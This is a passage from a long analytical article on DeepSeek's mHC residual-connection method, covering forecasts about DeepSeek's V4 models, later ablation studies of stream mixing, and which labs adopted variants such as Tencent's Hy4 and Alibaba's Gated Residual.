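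This skill depends on having plenty of hardware to experiment with. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*, written after R1's release, argued that DeepSeek could innovate at every level because it mostly ran its own data centers. It estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. DeepSeek had fewer chips than OpenAI or Google, but far more than the small companies McConnon hoped would train models.

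### Limits of judging a lab by its papers

DeepSeek chose which result to publish, so outsiders can't tell from one successful paper whether it tested 20 ideas and wrote up the only one that worked, or tested one idea and got it right. The second would show much better judgment.

A company's papers can leave out its setbacks, so DeepSeek's published successes alone would have given too favourable a view of it in 2025. Business Insider, citing The Information, reported that DeepSeek postponed its R2 model that year because Liang Wenfeng was dissatisfied with its performance, and that a shortage of advanced chips caused further problems.

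Sun's praise for "rapid experimentation" is also hard to check. ByteDance published HC in September 2024, so DeepSeek could have spent up to 15 months on mHC, and the paper doesn't date its experiments. DeepSeek did publish quickly, releasing an expanded R1 paper and another on Engram, a technique for getting around the limited memory on AI chips, within two weeks of the mHC paper. But it may have finished some of that work much earlier.

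Zhang Ruiwang, an information systems architect in Beijing, said DeepSeek wanted to use these papers to prove that better infrastructure could make models more efficient and improve their performance. His comments appeared in The Star's *DeepSeek stays mum on next AI model release* (2026), a South China Morning Post story from mid-January. His reading is more modest than Sun's and fits the contents of both the mHC and Engram papers.

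The expanded R1 paper suggested that all 18 core scientists behind DeepSeek's models had stayed, along with many of R1's 176 contributors, despite fierce competition for talent. Keeping them probably matters more to DeepSeek's future than any one method. But this was becoming harder, since by April DeepSeek reportedly wanted outside investors mainly to stop researchers from leaving.

A paper also can't rank DeepSeek against companies that publish less, which is why Techzine allowed that American rivals might already be ahead.

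### Openness as a strategy

The South China Morning Post linked the mHC paper to a wider change in Chinese AI. The opening of its 1 January report, reproduced by OODA Loop, described an "increasingly open, collaborative culture" in which companies were publishing a growing share of their research.

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* offers good evidence for this change, noting that Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began releasing the weights of some of its leading ones. According to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, Chinese companies share models, papers and the tools for running the models because they want other businesses to build products on them.

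DeepSeek influenced how other labs work as well as what they publish. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* cites an article in which the Chinese outlet 36Kr says the company's flat hierarchy, reliance on young talent and open research culture shaped management decisions elsewhere. In the same article, 36Kr declared a "post-DeepSeek era" and quoted an employee of Qwen, Alibaba's model team, as saying that "the golden age of nonprofit AI development is over". The remark casts doubt on whether the culture Su praised will last, since companies under pressure to make money have more reason to keep good methods secret.

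Openness, which Su called a "differentiator", set DeepSeek apart from American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic much more than from its Chinese rivals. ByteDance, for example, had published the idea on which mHC is based.

The claim that openness is an advantage is harder to assess. One benefit is free criticism from outsiders. Less than two weeks after DeepSeek's paper appeared, Yang and Gao published mHC-lite, which avoids the errors that the Sinkhorn-Knopp rounds can leave. DeepSeek's V4 technical report still describes the repeated rounds, so the company doesn't seem to have adopted their solution. Openness may also help attract researchers and customers, but it gives rivals the method for free.

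DeepSeek's openness also had limits. The mHC paper gave the equations and described the engineering, but DeepSeek withheld its specialized code and the results of its large-scale training experiments. It later became more open about its tools, releasing programming tools and libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips just before China's National Day holiday on 1 October. They match the components it had already released for Nvidia's chips, according to TMTPost's *deepseek为什么要在此时拥抱华为？* (2026).

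### Chip shortages as an explanation

Much of the coverage attributed DeepSeek's inventiveness, including mHC, to its lack of chips. Bloomberg's story in The Star said that US restrictions had "forced researchers to pursue unconventional methods and architectures".

The explanation fits mHC's engineering better than its method. DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia designed with slower links between chips to comply with US export rules. Slow links give engineers a strong reason to run calculations while data is in transit, as DeepSeek's engineers did for V3 and again for mHC.

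But a chip shortage is a poor explanation for multiple residual streams. ByteDance developed HC, and Google, which designs its own chips and has vast computing power, put four streams into Gemma 3n. mHC also makes each training step slower, so it isn't an obvious way to cope with a shortage.

The restrictions also held DeepSeek back, as the trouble with R2 suggests. With unlimited chips, the company might well have published mHC sooner, though we can't know.

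Despite better engineering, DeepSeek still relied on Nvidia chips in 2026. ChinaTalk reports that V4 was trained on them, although Huawei's chips could run it. Feng's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (June 2026) described Chinese chips as successful at running models but still struggling with the much more complex job of training them. DeepSeek has started developing its own chip, according to a Reuters report cited in TMTPost's *Deepseek决定自造“芯脏”* (2026). The project is at an early stage, and the chip is meant for running models rather than training them.

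### Users and distribution

Business Insider ended its article with the point that a lab can be excellent at engineering and still struggle to win customers. It cited its June 2025 piece by Alistair Barr, who wrote that DeepSeek's updates to R1 had attracted little attention in the tech industry and argued that the company lacked the reach of OpenAI and Google, especially in Western markets.

DeepSeek had plenty of users, although Barr's view was reasonable for the West in mid-2025. According to a headline summary of 6 January 2026 on the South China Morning Post's DeepSeek page, the company had nearly 131.5 million monthly users, up 90%. In December 2025, the newspaper covered a report that ranked DeepSeek's chatbot second among China's consumer AI apps, behind ByteDance's Doubao.

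Caixin's *Why ByteDance Matters More Than DeepSeek in the Global AI Race* (2026) contradicts Sun and Langlais in its title. That view is reasonable even on mHC alone, since ByteDance had both the original idea and the more popular app.

By June 2026 DeepSeek was also doing better with Western businesses. Hale (2026), in *Many US tech firms are turning to China's DeepSeek*, attributed this to the rising cost of American AI. DeepSeek's engineering may have helped indirectly by keeping its prices low, but customers who choose a model for its low price don't need to know how its layers connect.

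### Forecasts of DeepSeek's next model

Analysts and reporters also made predictions. According to MEXC, Florian Brand, a doctoral researcher at Trier University, told reporters that DeepSeek's papers often indicate which models are coming. Most of the forecasts below relied on that pattern.

| Date in 2026 | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Bloomberg: R2 is expected around the Spring Festival in February | Wrong. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April |
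| 2 January | Bloomberg Intelligence: R2 could launch within months and has the potential to "upend the global AI sector again" | Mostly wrong. A flagship model came within four months, but it wasn't R2 and it caused little upheaval |
| 2 January | Su: mHC will "definitely be implemented in their new model" | Right. V4 uses mHC |
| 2 January | Su: rival labs could develop their own versions | Right for academic groups and smaller companies, unknown for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic |
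| 2 January | Sun: there is "most likely no standalone R2 coming" | Right so far |
| 2 January | Sun: mHC could form the backbone of V4 | Right that V4 would use it, though "backbone" was generous |
| 2 January | Sun: DeepSeek can again "bypass compute bottlenecks and unlock leaps in intelligence" | Mostly wrong. V4 improved on earlier DeepSeek models but trailed the leading American ones |
| 14 January | Zhang: a release around the Lunar New Year would not be expected to stun the world | Right about the reaction, although the release came later |

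Su's "definitely" was a fairly safe prediction. The paper mentioned large-scale training inside the company, which suggested that DeepSeek already meant to use mHC in a product. Liang had also uploaded the paper himself, as he had done with the R1 and V3 papers, while other researchers usually uploaded work less closely tied to products. His upload is a useful sign of what the company considered important, though only weak evidence that he worked on the details.

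Sun's forecast about R2 was more impressive because much of the press expected the opposite. She reasoned that DeepSeek had already integrated its R1 updates into V3. R1 began as a separate reasoning model built on V3, but once the main model could reason too, DeepSeek had little need for a second product line, and improvements like mHC would naturally go into V4. In September the company continued the V series with V4.1 Flash.

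The press had been wrong about R2's date before. In early 2025, Reuters reported, in a story carried by Nukta as *DeepSeek rushes to launch new AI model as China goes all in* (2025), that DeepSeek had planned to release R2 in May and now wanted to release it even sooner. After May passed, attention moved to the Lunar New Year on 17 February 2026, largely because R1 had come out shortly before the previous year's holiday, though one release is weak evidence of a pattern. V4 arrived more than nine weeks after the holiday.

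TMTPost's *DeepSeek Unveils New AI Development Method in Research Paper* (2026) attributed the release date to DeepSeek, which made the date look firmer. This was probably a mistake, since Bloomberg had described the date only as an expectation, and DeepSeek declined to comment when the South China Morning Post asked about a Lunar New Year release of V4.

Sun's term "backbone" slightly overstates mHC's role. When DeepSeek launched V4, it singled out a new attention design as a major change, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026).

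V4 settled one doubt about the paper. In January, Guo had cautioned that nobody could yet conclude that mHC would work at the frontier, because DeepSeek had published tests only on models with up to 27 billion parameters. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, about 60 times as many, so DeepSeek could evidently train a very large model with the method. This makes the paper's vague claim about in-house experiments more believable.

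Opinions of the finished model, V4, were mixed. Neil Shah, Sun's colleague at Counterpoint, called it "a major show of strength", quoted in Harici's *China's DeepSeek challenges rivals with high-performance, low-cost V4 AI model* (2026). Trivium China judged in *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026) that V4 clearly lagged behind the leading American models and might not even beat the best Chinese ones. Benchmark data in a Reuters report by Baptista placed V4-Pro among the leading open-weight models but not clearly ahead of them, with Kimi and Qwen narrowing the gap.

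Langlais was writing about engineering ability when he described DeepSeek as a frontier lab, and V4 supports that description, because few companies could have trained and released a model of that size with a new kind of residual connection. The description would fit less well if it referred to the quality of DeepSeek's models, which in April were close to the frontier but not on it. Sun made the stronger claim that DeepSeek's engineering ability would let it get around its shortage of computing power and produce leaps in intelligence, and V4 didn't support that claim.

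## How mHC performed in later models and studies

DeepSeek showed with V4-Pro that it could train a 1.6-trillion-parameter model using mHC. Most January interpretations of the paper also depended on mHC making a model of that size better than ordinary residual connections would have, which is much harder to establish.

### mHC in DeepSeek V4

V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, both from April 2026, use the January recipe, with four residual streams and 20 Sinkhorn-Knopp rounds.

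| | 27B test model | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 27 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 4.14 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Layers | 30 | 43 | 61 |
| Training tokens | 262 billion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |

V4-Pro took about 1,500 times as much compute to train as the 27B model, by the usual estimate. It is also twice as deep, with about 122 mixing steps instead of 60. Plain HC had a peak gain of nearly 3,000 over 60 steps, and at the same average growth per step, the gain over 122 steps would exceed 10 million. A model this deep with several streams therefore needs some limit on the mixing.

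DeepSeek's V4 technical report is blunter about HC than the company's researchers were in January. It says deep networks with HC "frequently exhibit numerical instability", but gives no figures for this.

The loss also spiked repeatedly during V4's training, and restarting from an earlier saved copy of the model only postponed the next spike. DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which the routing (the choice of experts for each token) seemed to make worse. It found that it could cap certain values inside the experts at 10 and choose experts using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. The second remedy adds about 20% to training time while it is switched on, so DeepSeek used it only after a spike.

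mHC therefore didn't spare DeepSeek the kind of trouble that PYMNTS had hoped it would prevent. That isn't really a failure of the method, because the constraint limits only what happens when streams mix, and these extreme values arose inside the layers. But without a similar run that used ordinary residual connections, nobody can say whether mHC made the spikes rarer, more frequent or neither.

In its V4 report, DeepSeek again puts mHC's overhead at 6.7% and refers readers to the January paper for details, so it may be repeating the old measurement. The report gives the overhead as a share of one pipeline stage, in which a machine runs the forward pass for some data and the backward pass for other data at the same time, rather than as a share of the whole training run.

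Outside measurements make the figure believable for a model as wide as V4-Pro. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that mHC added about 27% to training time when the model's vectors had 1,024 numbers, but only 7% when they had 6,144. V4-Pro's have 7,168. The overhead shrinks because mHC's work grows in proportion to the width, while the work inside the experts grows with the square of the width. Zhang and colleagues used specialized code and models of eight layers, so they probably missed some of the time a full-size model spends on communication. Members of the same group had reported an overhead of about 15% with their own code in *xHC*.

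The V4 report's account of the architecture and pretraining doesn't compare V4 with a version that lacks mHC. Its closest comparison is with the older DeepSeek-V3.2, which uses ordinary residual connections. Before any fine-tuning, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on 17 of 24 benchmarks with about a third of the parameters per token. But DeepSeek had also changed the attention design, the training data and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). Its researchers credit the combination, and the scores can't show how much of the improvement came from mHC.

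### Why V4's low prices say little about mHC

V4's best-known advantage is its efficiency with very long inputs. At a million tokens, storing and searching the attention cache, which has entries for every token, takes up a large share of the memory and compute needed to run a model.

V4 mostly alternates between two kinds of attention layer. The first merges the stored entries for every 4 tokens into one and uses only the most relevant merged entries, up to 512 in V4-Flash and 1,024 in V4-Pro. The second merges the entries for every 128 tokens into one and uses all the merged entries. After a million tokens, the first kind has 250,000 merged entries but uses at most about 1,000, and the second has about 7,800. Both also use the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

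At that length, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache. V4-Flash needs 10% of the computation and 7% of the cache. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, likewise credits the compressed attention for these savings.

mHC can't have contributed to the smaller cache. Attention stores numbers computed from the single vector that a layer receives after the network has combined the four streams, so the cache would be the same size with one stream. Nor does mHC do less work per token when the input is long. In *xHC*, the researchers found that mHC added 11.4% to the time a model took to read a prompt of about 2,000 tokens. The percentage should be lower for long prompts, where attention takes up more of the time.

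DeepSeek's low prices are also weak evidence about mHC. When DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash on 10 September, it linked the savings to a cache that needs a quarter of the fast chip memory and an eighth of the disk space. According to Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, a million tokens of new input cost $0.15 at off-peak times, while cached input costs $0.003. This fiftyfold discount can affect the bill of an AI agent that works on the same code all day more than any other price, because the agent sends mostly repeated text.

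### Single-Pass mHC in V4.1-Flash

V4.1-Flash includes one saving in mHC itself. In V4, each layer reads a weighted sum of the four streams, and the weights depend on the full contents of all four. The chip processes the streams piece by piece and can't finish computing the weights until it reaches the last piece, so it has to fetch the streams again to form the sum.

Single-Pass mHC computes those reading weights one step earlier, during the preceding attention or feed-forward step. Raschka explains that each step still works out its own mixing and writing weights from the current streams, and also prepares the reading weights for the next step. When the chip next goes through the streams, it can do everything in one pass:

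1. It loads a piece of the four streams, mixes them and adds the latest layer's result.
2. It applies the reading weights it already has to form that piece of the next layer's input.
3. It uses the same piece to help compute the weights it will need later, and writes the updated streams back to memory.

According to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash technical report, V4's code moves $(4n+4)d$ numbers to or from memory per token at each step, where $n$ is the number of streams and $d$ is the vector length. Single-Pass mHC moves $(2n+2)d$, the minimum possible. With four streams, memory traffic falls from 20 vectors to 10. Six of the ten vectors saved come from better code, which would also have cut the original mHC to 14 vectors. Computing the reading weights early saves the other four.

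V4.1-Flash has 80 such steps and vectors of 5,120 numbers, so it moves about 4 million fewer numbers for each token it generates. Single-Pass mHC doesn't reduce the training overhead, because DeepSeek kept its existing code for pretraining.

The drawback is that the reading weights are slightly out of date. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that this does little harm. They computed the weights for four consecutive steps from the streams before the first step, and their 15B model reached the same loss as one that updated the weights at every step. With eight steps, the loss rose by 0.002. Their design didn't mix the streams, so the test isn't quite the same, but a delay of one step looks safe.

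DeepSeek evidently still thought mHC was worth using after months of experience with V4. It offered V4-Pro commercially for only a short time. From 14 September, it redirected requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash, saying the newer model had done better in tests of performance, cost and speed. It said the redirection would continue until V4.1-Pro launched.

### How V4-Flash uses its four streams

On 27 September the Chinese AI news site Synced published an article titled *DeepSeek mHC多流残差坍塌失效了？* ("Have the multiple streams in DeepSeek's mHC collapsed and stopped working?") (Synced, 2026). It summarised the study by Zhao and colleagues at Huawei, whose findings are milder than the headline. The text refers to the researchers as "we", so they probably wrote it themselves and it isn't an independent assessment.

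Zhao and colleagues examined the version of V4-Flash dated 31 July. They ran it on 512 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and recorded the weights at all 86 attention and feed-forward steps. To measure how many streams a step really uses, they converted its reading or writing weights into shares $p_1$ to $p_4$ that sum to 1, and calculated

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{p_1^2 + p_2^2 + p_3^2 + p_4^2}$$

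The count is 4 when four streams have equal weights and 1 when a single stream has all the weight. Weights of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% give about 1.9. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing. The formula uses only the weights, so a stream with a small weight but large values could contribute more than the count indicates.

The researchers then removed paths from the finished model, scaling up the remaining weights to keep their total the same. They tested each version on six benchmarks covering science questions, common sense, exam knowledge and arithmetic.

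| Change to V4-Flash | Average score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.22 | – |
| Remove the weakest reading path for each token at every step | 83.84 | −0.38 |
| Remove the weakest writing path | 84.17 | −0.05 |
| Keep only the two strongest reading paths | 81.30 | −2.92 |
| Keep only the two strongest writing paths | 77.63 | −6.59 |
| Remove mixing from layers 22–42 | 84.26 | +0.04 |
| Remove mixing from all layers | 80.94 | −3.28 |

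The large drop with only two writing paths came mostly from GSM8K, the arithmetic test, where the score fell from 95.8 to 58.2. Most of the other scores barely changed. GSM8K is the only one of the six tests that requires the model to write out a worked answer, so small errors may build up from token to token.

The weakest stream differs from step to step, so DeepSeek couldn't have saved anything by deleting one stream throughout. The first half of the network reads mainly from two of the streams, and the second half mainly from the other two. The four streams also hold clearly different contents after the first layer. An earlier study by Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov did find a collapse, with one stream dominating throughout, but in HC models of only 120 and 360 million parameters.

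The headline is closer to the truth for layers 22–42, at least about mixing. The tables there are almost identity matrices, so they barely change the streams. Zhao and colleagues can't tell why, because they had only the finished model and no data recorded during training. The later layers may not need mixing, or the Sinkhorn-Knopp procedure may make it hard for the network to learn.

Later research has built on the mHC paper rather than disputed it. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) cites it and tries training different streams for different objectives, instead of letting their roles emerge during training.

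Alibaba's Qwen team reports in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) that restricting each step to its two most heavily weighted streams barely increased the loss at first but hurt the model as training continued. This is a reason not to read too much into the two-stream figure.

### Whether the streams need mixing

Removing the mixing from V4-Flash's first 22 layers raised perplexity by 41%. This shows that V4-Flash came to depend on mixing during training, but not that mixing is essential. A network trained without it from the start can develop differently, so the better test is to train both kinds and compare them.

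Zhang and colleagues removed the mixing from mHC by replacing its mixing tables with the identity matrix, and left the rest unchanged. The Qwen team's alternative, Gated Residual, also has no mixing, but it gives each number in each stream its own weight when reading the streams, while mHC uses one weight for a whole stream.

| Test | Ordinary | mHC | Four streams without mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
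| Qwen, 25B, loss | 1.617 | 1.594 | 1.590 |
| Qwen, 25B, average over nine benchmarks | 50.9 | 54.5 | 54.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 15B, loss | 1.678 | 1.659 | 1.660 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 15B, average over five benchmarks | 52.4 | 55.0 | 55.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 30B, loss | 1.579 | 1.561 | 1.561 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 30B, average over fourteen benchmarks | 59.3 | 62.9 | 62.8 |

These results support mHC as a replacement for ordinary residual connections. mHC lowered the loss by 0.018 to 0.023, close to DeepSeek's 0.021, and raised average scores by 2.6 to 3.6 points. The Qwen team's result is especially valuable because the team competes directly with DeepSeek and has no link to *xHC*.

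The results are much worse for the constraint on mixing, which is the part of mHC that DeepSeek added. Models with no mixing, and therefore nothing to constrain, did just as well. The differences between the last two columns are small enough to be noise.

These comparisons confirm the January result, but only at roughly the scale of DeepSeek's own 27B test. The largest model compared has 30B parameters and uses only 2B per token. For larger models, the case that mHC improves quality rests on extrapolation and on DeepSeek's continued use of it.

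The new results seem to contradict DeepSeek's preliminary experiment with plain HC, in which learned mixing accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 reduction in loss. Zhang and colleagues' other tests explain most of the difference. They trained models in which every stream had the same fixed reading and writing weights, so that only the mixing could help:

| 15B model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary residual connections | 1.678 |
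| Fixed weights, doubly stochastic mixing | 1.678 |
| Fixed weights, unconstrained mixing | 1.660 |
| Learned weights, no mixing | 1.660 |
| Learned weights, unconstrained mixing | 1.657 |

Either unconstrained mixing or learned reading and writing weights alone gives nearly the full benefit, so whichever researchers add second appears to contribute little. DeepSeek added mixing first, so the benefit appeared to come from mixing. Its experiment also used plain HC, where the mixing was unconstrained.

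Simple algebra explains why the doubly stochastic version gained nothing in this test. Suppose a layer writes its result equally into all four streams, with a weight of 1, and a later layer reads each stream with a weight of one quarter. If $H$ is the combined mixing table for the steps in between, the earlier result reaches the later layer multiplied by

$$c = \tfrac{1}{4} \times (\text{the sum of all 16 entries of } H)$$

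In a doubly stochastic table, each of the four rows sums to 1, so the entries sum to 4 and $c$ is always 1. The network therefore behaves exactly like one with ordinary residual connections. Without the constraint, the entries can sum to any number, so the network can strengthen useful earlier results, weaken others or subtract them.

Learned reading and writing weights can do much the same thing more safely. With no mixing, $c$ is the sum, over the four streams, of the writing weight times the reading weight. mHC's limits on those weights keep $c$ between 0 and 8, however many layers lie in between. DeepSeek was therefore right to worry about compounding, but a network can avoid the problem by not mixing the streams. This is the simplest design that DeepSeek's constraint allows, since the identity matrix is doubly stochastic.

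Zhang and colleagues also questioned mHC's stability, which had been its main selling point. They trained 64-layer 230B models at ten times the normal learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. This kind of test is meant to reveal weaknesses that would otherwise appear only in larger or longer runs. The mHC model's gradients spiked to about 1.9 million, while the gradients of two versions without mixing remained stable.

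This striking result deserves some caution. Nobody would choose such a learning rate for a real model, and the researchers were promoting their own design, SimpleHC, which removes the mixing and reads the streams from memory less often. Their implementation of mHC may also differ from DeepSeek's. DeepSeek finished training V4-Pro, which has almost as many mixing steps as the stress-test model. Still, the test shows that limiting the mixing tables does not guarantee stable training.

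The case for SimpleHC is stronger on speed. At the largest width tested, it added 2.4% to training time, compared with about 7% for mHC. Removing only the mixing saved almost no time at that width, because efficient code already does the mixing while it updates the streams. The Qwen team, however, reports that leaving out the mixing saves one full read of the streams at every step when running the model. The results may differ because the teams wrote their code differently.

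### Other constraints on mixing

Other researchers kept the mixing but changed how the tables are constrained. mHC-lite and KromHC, for example, build doubly stochastic tables exactly, without Sinkhorn-Knopp rounds. In April, Dandachi and Diggs-Galligan proposed another exact method, go-mHC, based on orthostochastic matrices. In its simplest form, it squares every entry of a rotation matrix. A 30-degree rotation has rows (0.87, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.87). Squaring the entries gives (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), so each row and column sums to 1. These methods fix the small errors that Sinkhorn-Knopp leaves, but that can't help much if constrained mixing itself adds little.

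Two groups questioned the doubly stochastic rule. In March, Liu, Zhang and Li proposed a constraint based on the spectral norm, which measures the most a table can lengthen any combination of streams. Limiting this norm prevents runaway growth without requiring every entry to be positive, so one stream can be subtracted from another. In September, Guo and colleagues proposed rotating the four streams. A rotation preserves the total size of the signal but doesn't average the streams, so it avoids mHC's tendency to make them more alike.

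Both ideas address real weaknesses. However, according to Zhang and colleagues, Guo and colleagues also found that mHC kept most of its quality without mixing. Any new rule for mixing now has to beat mHC without mixing, which needs no such rule. In Zhang and colleagues' 15B tests, even completely free mixing beat it by only 0.003 in loss and 0.8 points in average score.

### Which labs adopted mHC

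Lian Jye Su of Omdia predicted in January that rival labs would develop their own versions of mHC. By December several labs had done so, including two of China's largest technology companies, but most of these labs changed the method.

| Developer | Model | Total parameters | Residual design |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | mHC |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | Single-Pass mHC |
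| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 314 billion | Modified mHC |
| Tencent | Hy4 Preview | 770 billion | Four streams without mixing |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion, plus 51 billion in lookup tables | Gated Residual, with four streams and no mixing |

Zhang and colleagues also cite GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, as a leading model with an HC-based design, without specifying which version.

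Tencent departed most clearly from DeepSeek's constraint with Hy4 Preview, an open-weight model that Willison (2026) dates to 29 August in *Introducing Hy4 Preview*. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* model card lists 78 layers, four residual streams and "identity Hyper-Connections". In *关于你的deepseek mHC可能不需要"m*, Hugging Face user gl12b points out that the card cites an article on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu whose title suggests that mHC may not need the "m". The article concluded that HC with identity matrices is better than mHC. The 25B and 30B tests support the weaker conclusion that the two are about equal, but equal quality with a simpler design is a good enough reason to leave the constraint out.

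The Qwen team reached a similar design by starting from the simplest version and adding only what helped. It began with a variant of AltUp, the Google technique used in Gemma 3n. In this variant, each layer writes to one of four streams in turn, which alone lowered the loss by about 0.01. Replacing fixed learned weights for reading and writing with weights that respond to each token lowered the loss by only another 0.002, but raised the benchmark average by two points. Mixing between streams brought no significant improvement, so the team dropped it. The team reports that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next trained without any loss spikes, though other changes, including a new optimizer, contributed.

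Moonshot's Kimi team took a different approach with Attention Residuals, published in March. mHC carries four running totals up through the network, while Attention Residuals gives each layer a weighted mix of the separate outputs of earlier layers. In the Qwen team's tests on 28-layer models, the full version reached a loss of 1.762, the same as Gated Residual, compared with 1.789 for ordinary connections. Gated Residual includes an extra gate that also helps other designs, and adding it to the full version of Attention Residuals gave a slightly better loss of 1.758. The full version has to keep the output of every earlier step available. A version that keeps fewer outputs, by adding them together in groups of four, reached 1.768 with the gate.

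Su's forecast was therefore right for large companies as well as academic groups and startups. But Tencent and Alibaba adopted the multiple streams, which ByteDance and Google had introduced before DeepSeek, and left out the constraint that gives mHC its name. DeepSeek's paper may still have encouraged them by showing that several streams could work in a larger model with modest overhead. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic haven't disclosed what kind of residual connections their leading models use, so the forecast remains untested for DeepSeek's most important rivals.
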